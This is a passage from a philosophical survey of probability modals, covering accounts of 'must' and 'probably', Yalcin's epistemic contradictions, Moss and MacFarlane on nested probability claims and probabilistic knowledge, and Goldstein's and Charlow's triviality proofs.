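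A third scene counts against the maximal account. Lisa's phone reports rain, and she says, "It must be raining, but there's a chance that it isn't." This is fairly acceptable, whereas "it must be raining, but it might not be" is odd. Suppose such reports are wrong 2% of the time. On Del Pinal's account, "must" and "might" both carry the assumption that the phone is working normally, which gives rain probability 1 and makes "it might not be" false. "There's a chance" carries no such assumption, so it can be true because of the 2% of reports that are wrong. The threshold account also gives the right verdicts here, since 0.98 is above 0.95 and 0.02 is below 0.05. The cases of Elli and Jasmine are therefore better evidence for choosing between the threshold account and Del Pinal's.

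The lottery gives another reason to prefer Del Pinal's account. With a thousand tickets, each has a 0.999 chance of losing. If "must" meant "with probability above 0.95", we could say of every ticket that it must lose, while knowing that one of them will win. Probability 1 given some fixed assumptions avoids this problem, because if two statements each have it, so does their conjunction. On Del Pinal's account, "must" is therefore a normal modal operator, like □, although what must be so can turn out false in abnormal circumstances. In this respect "must" resembles the certainty of the gambler who is wrongly convinced that a die has landed even.

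Chung and Mascarenhas make "must" depend on explanation instead. Roughly, "it must be raining" is true when rain is the only good enough explanation of the evidence, such as a visitor's wet hair. How well rain explains the wet hair depends on the probability of wet hair given rain, rather than the probability of rain given wet hair. They find support in Korean, where the usual way to say "John must be home" is literally "only if John is home, it suffices".

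Their theory predicts that people who read about Linda will tend to accept "Linda must be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement". The 85% and 65% figures are for the question of which description is more probable, so they do not test this prediction directly. If the sentence is true because being a feminist bank teller is the *only* good enough explanation, then being a bank teller is not good enough, and "Linda must be a bank teller" is false. "Must" would then violate even the third axiom for "probably", that whatever follows from something probable is also probable. This is a serious drawback, because people use "must" to draw conclusions, as Elli does about her watch.

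## Whether a probability statement is true or false

In PD4 and related logics, "there is an 80% chance of rain" is true at some worlds and false at others. A logician can therefore negate it, put it after "if", or give it a probability of its own. Many philosophers of language doubt that the everyday word "probably" works this way. They think someone who says "it is probably raining" expresses her confidence in rain without describing a chance, her evidence or her own mind.

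### Supposing what is probably false

Suppose it is raining, but Anna is indoors and all her evidence points to a dry day. "It is raining" is true at her world, but the distribution that represents her evidence gives rain a probability of 0.1. A modal semantics therefore makes "it is raining and it is probably not raining" true, although nobody could sensibly say it.

A sentence can be absurd to say without being a contradiction. G. E. Moore's example was of the form "it is raining and I do not know that it is raining". This could be true, but anyone who asserts it presents herself as both knowing and not knowing that it is raining. A defender of the modal semantics might explain the sentence with "probably" in the same way. Yalcin argues in *Epistemic Modals* (2007) that this explanation fails, because the two kinds of sentence behave differently after "suppose" and "if".

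| Use | "It is raining and I do not know that it is raining" | "It is raining and it might not be raining" |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | odd | odd |
| After "suppose" | fine | odd |
| After "if" | fine: "then there is something I do not know" | odd, however the sentence ends |

Yalcin says that probability operators raise the same problem as "might". If "it is not raining" and "it might be raining" can both be true, we should be able to suppose that they are, but we cannot. If they cannot both be true, then by classical logic "it might be raining" implies "it is raining", which is absurd.

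Yalcin escapes the dilemma by changing what it means for a conclusion to follow. He treats a state of information as a set of worlds. A state accepts "it is raining" if it rains in every world in the set, and accepts "it might be raining" if it rains in at least one. A conclusion follows from some premises if every state that accepts the premises also accepts the conclusion. No state accepts both "it is not raining" and "it might be raining", so the two are incompatible. But a state that contains both wet and dry worlds accepts "it might be raining" without accepting "it is raining", so the second does not follow from the first.

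This kind of consequence preserves acceptance but not high probability. For example, it allows the step from "ticket 1 did not win" to "it is not the case that ticket 1 might have won", but someone who is 99% sure of the premise should not be 99% sure of the conclusion.

Yalcin also asks us to suppose that there is no lead on Pluto and that nobody has any evidence on the question. Many people want to say that "there might be lead on Pluto" is then not true, although everybody's evidence leaves it open. This suggests that "might" depends on the information we have been asked to take for granted, not on anyone's evidence. But "Cheerios may reduce the risk of heart disease" sounds like a report of research. Yalcin explains this by saying that in such conversations people try to take for granted only what the experts know. This explanation partly agrees with the modal view, since it makes the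 claim right or wrong depending on what the experts know.

### One sentence with two uses of "probably"

The rival accounts differ most clearly over nested sentences. In the earlier box example, 60% of the coins have a 0.6 chance of heads and the rest are double-tailed, so a randomly drawn coin has a 0.36 probability of landing heads. Suppose someone has drawn a coin, tossed it and covered it. PD4 makes "probably, the coin probably landed heads" true if the inner "probably" is about the chance before the toss, since that chance was probably 0.6.

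The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument*, took "probably" to show how firmly a speaker commits herself. On this view, as Botting (2018) explains in *Toulmin's modal qualifiers*, saying "it will probably rain this evening" does the same thing as saying "I assert guardedly that it will rain this evening". The content is that it will rain, and the guardedness is not part of it. This works for simple sentences but not for the one about the coin. Toulmin's account seems to make that sentence a doubly guarded assertion of heads, but the speaker thinks tails is more likely. "If it probably landed heads, take the bet" is also a problem for the account, because it does not assert heads at all, even guardedly.

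Eric Swanson instead treats the meaning of a sentence as a constraint on degrees of belief. Hearers who accept what the speaker says usually come to satisfy that constraint. For "It probably landed heads", the constraint is to give heads a probability above 1/2. "Not" and "if" can operate on a constraint but not on a degree of commitment. To interpret the nested sentence, though, we must also find something in a person's state of mind for the outer "probably" to constrain.

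Moss (2015), in *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary*, finds it in what a person would believe if she learned more. For Moss, the content of a sentence is a set of probability measures, and you believe the sentence if your own measure is in the set. The content of "the coin landed heads" is the set of measures that give heads probability 1. The context also supplies a partition for each "probably", and we evaluate "probably S" in three steps:

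1. For each cell of the partition, work out what your degrees of belief would be if you learned that the actual world is in that cell.
2. Collect the cells for which those degrees of belief would satisfy S.
3. Accept "probably S" if you give these cells a total probability above 1/2.

For the covered coin, the outer partition consists of the two types of coin. If you learned that the coin was one of the biased ones, you would give heads 0.6 and accept "it probably landed heads", but you would not accept it if you learned that the coin was double-tailed. Since you give the first cell 0.6, you accept the nested sentence, although you do not accept "it probably landed heads" on its own. On semantics like Yalcin's, by contrast, the outer "probably" adds nothing. The inner sentence tests your whole state of information, and the nested sentence fails because your overall probability for heads is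 only 0.36.

Moss's calculation is the same as the one for a single measure with a partition, except that the conversation determines the partition. MacFarlane (2019), in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, objects that this allows too many readings. After a roll of a fair die, the sentence "if it landed on a low number, from one to three, it probably landed on an odd number" is acceptable if the partition is "low" and "high", but not if the partition is the six faces, because two is low but not odd. MacFarlane cannot hear the second reading even when the conversation is about which face came up. English also doesn't seem to have a phrase for naming the partition.

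In MacFarlane's own semantics, as in Yalcin's, the outer operator has no effect, so he has to explain why nested sentences seem to mean something more. He thinks people make an understandable mistake. They reason that a biased coin would probably have landed heads and that the coin is probably biased, so it is probable that it probably landed heads. This form of argument is reliable for plain facts, but MacFarlane holds that it fails for statements about probability.

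Each side has something awkward to explain, and the coin example suggests why. The nested sentence sounds natural when the cells are types of coin, which had different chances of heads before the toss, but strange when the cells are results. People may therefore hear the inner "probably" as a statement about chance. If they do, PD4 already gives the right answer.

Moss gives cases that do not fit this suggestion. Eric has seen Liem wear green on 500 of 800 days, and Madeleine has seen him wear green on five of eight. Both are 62.5% confident that he is wearing green today, but only Eric can comfortably say that Liem is "definitely likely" to be wearing green. Eric cannot mean that the chance is definitely high, because Liem is already dressed and the chance is now 0 or 1. Madeleine can be sure that *her* evidence makes green likely, yet "definitely likely" is too strong for her. The outer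 word, here "definitely", seems to reflect how much evidence a speaker has and how easily new evidence would change their mind.

### A covered coin and a contradiction

A more formal objection descends from a proof that David Lewis published in 1976. Lewis considered the idea that your degree of belief in "if A, then B" is always your degree of belief in B given A. He showed that if "if" forms an ordinary proposition, then learning A could never change your degree of belief in B. Goldstein (2017), in *triviality results for probabilistic modals*, proves similar results for "probably" and for "it is *n* likely that". His simplest proof has four assumptions:

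1. Proposition: "heads is 50% likely" is true at some set of worlds, and a person has a degree of belief in it as she does in any other proposition.
2. Transparency: a person believes that heads is 50% likely exactly when her degree of belief in heads is 1/2.
3. Threshold: a person believes a proposition exactly when her degree of belief in it reaches some fixed level, say 0.9.
4. Updating: when a rational person learns a plain fact, her new degree of belief in any proposition is her old one given that fact, and the other assumptions still apply to her.

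The threshold lets people believe things without being certain of them. In *Believing Epistemic Contradictions*, Beddor and Goldstein (2017) describe a burglar who believes that a house is empty and also that someone may still be inside.

Suppose Anna knows that a coin is fair and that it has landed but is still covered. Let H be "it landed heads", T "it landed tails", and Q "heads is 50% likely". P gives her degrees of belief.

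1. P(H) is 1/2. By transparency she believes Q, so by the threshold P(Q) is at least 0.9.
2. If she learned H, her degree of belief in heads would be 1. By transparency she would no longer believe Q, so P(Q | H) is below 0.9.
3. If she learned T, her degree of belief in heads would be 0. For the same reason, P(Q | T) is below 0.9.
4. By the laws of probability, P(Q) = 1/2 × P(Q | H) + 1/2 × P(Q | T). This is an average of two numbers below 0.9, so P(Q) is below 0.9.

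Steps 1 and 4 contradict each other. The same proof works for any threshold and any degree of belief strictly between 0 and 1. If all four assumptions were true, a rational person would have to be certain, one way or the other, about everything.

Charlow (2019), in *Grading Modal Judgment*, reaches a similar result for "might" without a threshold. He assumes the S5 laws □A → A and ◇A → □◇A, because "it must be raining, but it isn't" and "it may be raining, but maybe it can't be" sound contradictory. Together these laws imply that a person's information is the same at every world compatible with it. If "they might hire Bob" is true at one of those worlds, it is true at all of them, so her degree of belief in it must be 1 or 0. Yet people say "they probably might hire Bob too" and seem to mean something by it.

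### What to give up

One can deny the first assumption, that "heads is 50% likely" is a proposition. In *dynamic semantics*, the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to a state of information, which here includes a probability measure. A plain sentence removes the worlds where it is false and adjusts the measure by conditioning. "Heads is 50% likely" is a test that leaves the state unchanged if heads has probability 1/2 and otherwise reduces it to an absurd state with no worlds. Degrees of belief then apply only to plain sentences, so P(Q) is undefined and the proof fails.

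Goldstein shows that the problem returns when "likely" applies to sentences that already contain it. Before anyone uncovers Anna's coin, "it landed heads" is 50% likely. "Heads is 50% likely" is 100% likely, because her state passes the test. No state except the absurd one accepts both sentences, so they count as mutually exclusive. By the addition rule, one or the other would then be 150% likely to hold. The addition rule must therefore fail for sentences about probability in a dynamic semantics of this kind. Lewis thought numbers that break the standard laws should not be called probabilities. Goldstein replies that the name is fair here because the operator represents the English word "probably".

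Moss also denies that these sentences express ordinary propositions, but she keeps the addition rule. Her outer "probably" applies to a group of cells in a partition, which is an ordinary proposition, rather than to the content of the inner sentence. Charlow calls this a proxy and would prefer people to have degrees of belief in modal claims themselves. He thinks such degrees of belief best explain why nobody should believe both that Bob probably might get the job and that he probably can't. Moss can explain this too, provided both claims use the same partitions. No cell then supports both "he might" and "he can't", so the two groups of cells cannot both have a probability above 1/2.

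The proof can also fail at the fourth assumption. If Q means that Anna's present evidence makes heads 50% likely, then P(Q | H) is 1, because her evidence before she looks is the same whether the coin shows heads or tails. When she looks and sees heads, she rejects Q, but she has learned both H and that she has seen the coin. Similarly, someone who is certain that it is noon, and an hour later certain that it is not, changes her mind without conditioning on anything she had previously left open. Goldstein considers a narrower limit on updating, which would exclude only complicated sentences that contain "probably", but this would not block the proof, because the proof conditions only on heads and tails.

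A third reply is that "heads is 50% likely" expresses different propositions in different contexts. Before Anna looks, it is about the evidence she has then, and afterwards it is about the evidence she has after looking. She continues to believe the first proposition and never believes the second. Each has an ordinary truth value, as the modal logics require.

But if "likely" is about evidence, Yalcin's examples are a problem again. "Suppose it landed heads and my evidence leaves it at 50%" is fine, while "suppose it landed heads and it is 50% likely that it did" is odd. Someone who holds that the content varies with context can answer that "suppose" adds whatever we are supposing to the relevant evidence. Silk's *How to Embed an Epistemic Modal* defends an account of this general type against objections from embedding, including Yalcin's.

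Disagreement is harder to explain this way. Suppose someone who has just seen Liem in a red shirt overhears Eric and says, "That's false, he's wearing red." If Eric was talking about his own evidence, what he said was true, but if he was talking about everyone's, he had no right to say it. Moss takes such cases to count against the view that "probably" describes evidence.

One can also reject transparency, as Williamson's clock example suggests. If the viewer's degrees of belief match her evidence, she is certain that the hand is between three and five but does not believe that her evidence makes this certain. Rejecting transparency allows probability statements to be true or false, but it separates being confident of something from believing that it is probable, which most people would regard as the same thing.

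### Degrees of belief as knowledge

Moss later argued in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that a degree of belief can itself be knowledge. Greco's *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss* describes the result as a harmony between what we believe, assert and know. Moss applies her view to a rodeo where 60% of the spectators climbed the fence to avoid paying. The organisers are justified in being 60% confident that a spectator called Elwood climbed it, and a civil court requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, yet they cannot sue him. According to Moss, this is because they do not *know* that he is 60% likely to have climbed it, since they cannot rule out that he is an exception.

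Knowledge must be true, which seems to imply that nobody can know the covered coin is 50% likely to have landed heads. The coin landed either heads or tails, and in either case, the argument goes, it is not 50% likely to have landed heads. Moss replies that this argument requires "certainly heads, or certainly tails", whereas we know only "certainly, heads or tails". MacFarlane agrees, but he finds a difficulty that this reply does not remove.

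Suppose you know that heads is 50% likely. When you look at the coin, you will become certain of heads or certain of tails. But if heads *is* 50% likely, then judged by what you know now, your new belief will be false. You must therefore expect to form a false belief by looking at the coin.

MacFarlane avoids this by making truth relative to the perspective from which someone assesses a belief. Your later belief is false from your present perspective but true from your later one. Moss rejects relative truth. In one of her examples, a criminal with misleading evidence believes that Bond is probably in London when he is not. Moss says that the belief may be justified but is simply false. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who says that it will probably rain says something false if the day stays dry, however good her charts were. MacFarlane doubts that Moss can even call such beliefs justified,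 because a justified belief is formed in a way that tends to lead to the truth and, as judged by someone with different information, these beliefs are not. In *Probabilistic Truth, Relativism, and Objective Chance*, Schimmelpfennig (2023) proposes a solution to the problem about truth and to a related one.

MacFarlane's other objection concerns luck. Many philosophers think you know something only if you could not easily have been wrong, meaning there is no similar world where you believe it and it is false. However Anna's coin landed, there is a similar world where it landed tails. "Heads is 50% likely" is true at that world only if the world is 50% likely to be one where the coin landed heads, and it is certain that the coin did not land heads there. Moss replies that this depends on how we describe the world. If we describe it only as the world where somebody flipped the coin a little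 harder, it may well be 50% likely to be one where the coin landed heads.

MacFarlane thinks this concedes too much to sceptics. It would let a sceptic take away a lottery player's knowledge that she probably lost by describing a world where her ticket wins. She would be right to answer that she vividly imagined winning when she bought the ticket, and that she still knows she probably lost. MacFarlane advises Moss to stop asking whether probabilistic contents are true at other worlds and to look for a different condition that excludes luck. He does not supply this condition, but Moss needs one because her explanation of the rodeo depends on a difference between knowledge and a merely justified degree of belief.

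Knowledge of chances does not raise these difficulties. If Anna knows that the chance of heads was 1/2 before the toss, she still knows this after seeing the coin. That claim is also true in the similar world where the coin landed tails.

### Readings on which the modal logic is safe

Goldstein's proof requires Anna to believe "heads is 50% likely" whenever her degree of belief in heads is 1/2, and to stop believing it when she sees how the coin landed. Only one of the three readings below meets both requirements.

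| Meaning of "heads is 50% likely" | Must she believe it whenever her degree of belief is 1/2? | Must she reject it if she sees heads? |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of heads before the toss was 1/2. | No, she may think that the coin was either double-headed or double-tailed. | No, a fair coin can land heads. |
| Ben is 50% sure of heads. | No, Ben may know more than she does. | No, Ben may not have looked. |
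| Heads is 50% likely, given whatever she herself has to go on. | Yes | Yes |

Long-run frequencies and the evidence in a named document belong with the first two readings. Yalcin's test divides the cases in the same way. "Suppose the coin landed heads, although the chance of heads was only 10%" is clear, and so is "suppose it landed heads, although Ben thinks that it probably didn't".

Charlow's proof has a similar limit, because it assumes that a person's degrees of belief and her "might" depend on the same information. He says that Gaifman's theory of higher-order probability fails because "possibly" obeys S5 in it. The bag of double-headed, fair and double-tailed coins is a counterexample to this claim, because "heads is possible", said of the chances after the draw, has probability 0.5 before the draw. Charlow's objection applies to Gaifman's theory only when both layers of probability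 represent one person's present evidence.

"It may land heads, but maybe it can't" is also a reasonable thing to say before the draw, as PD4 allows. But it sounds like a contradiction when someone says it about a coin that has already landed and is only reporting her own uncertainty. PD4 does not explain why.
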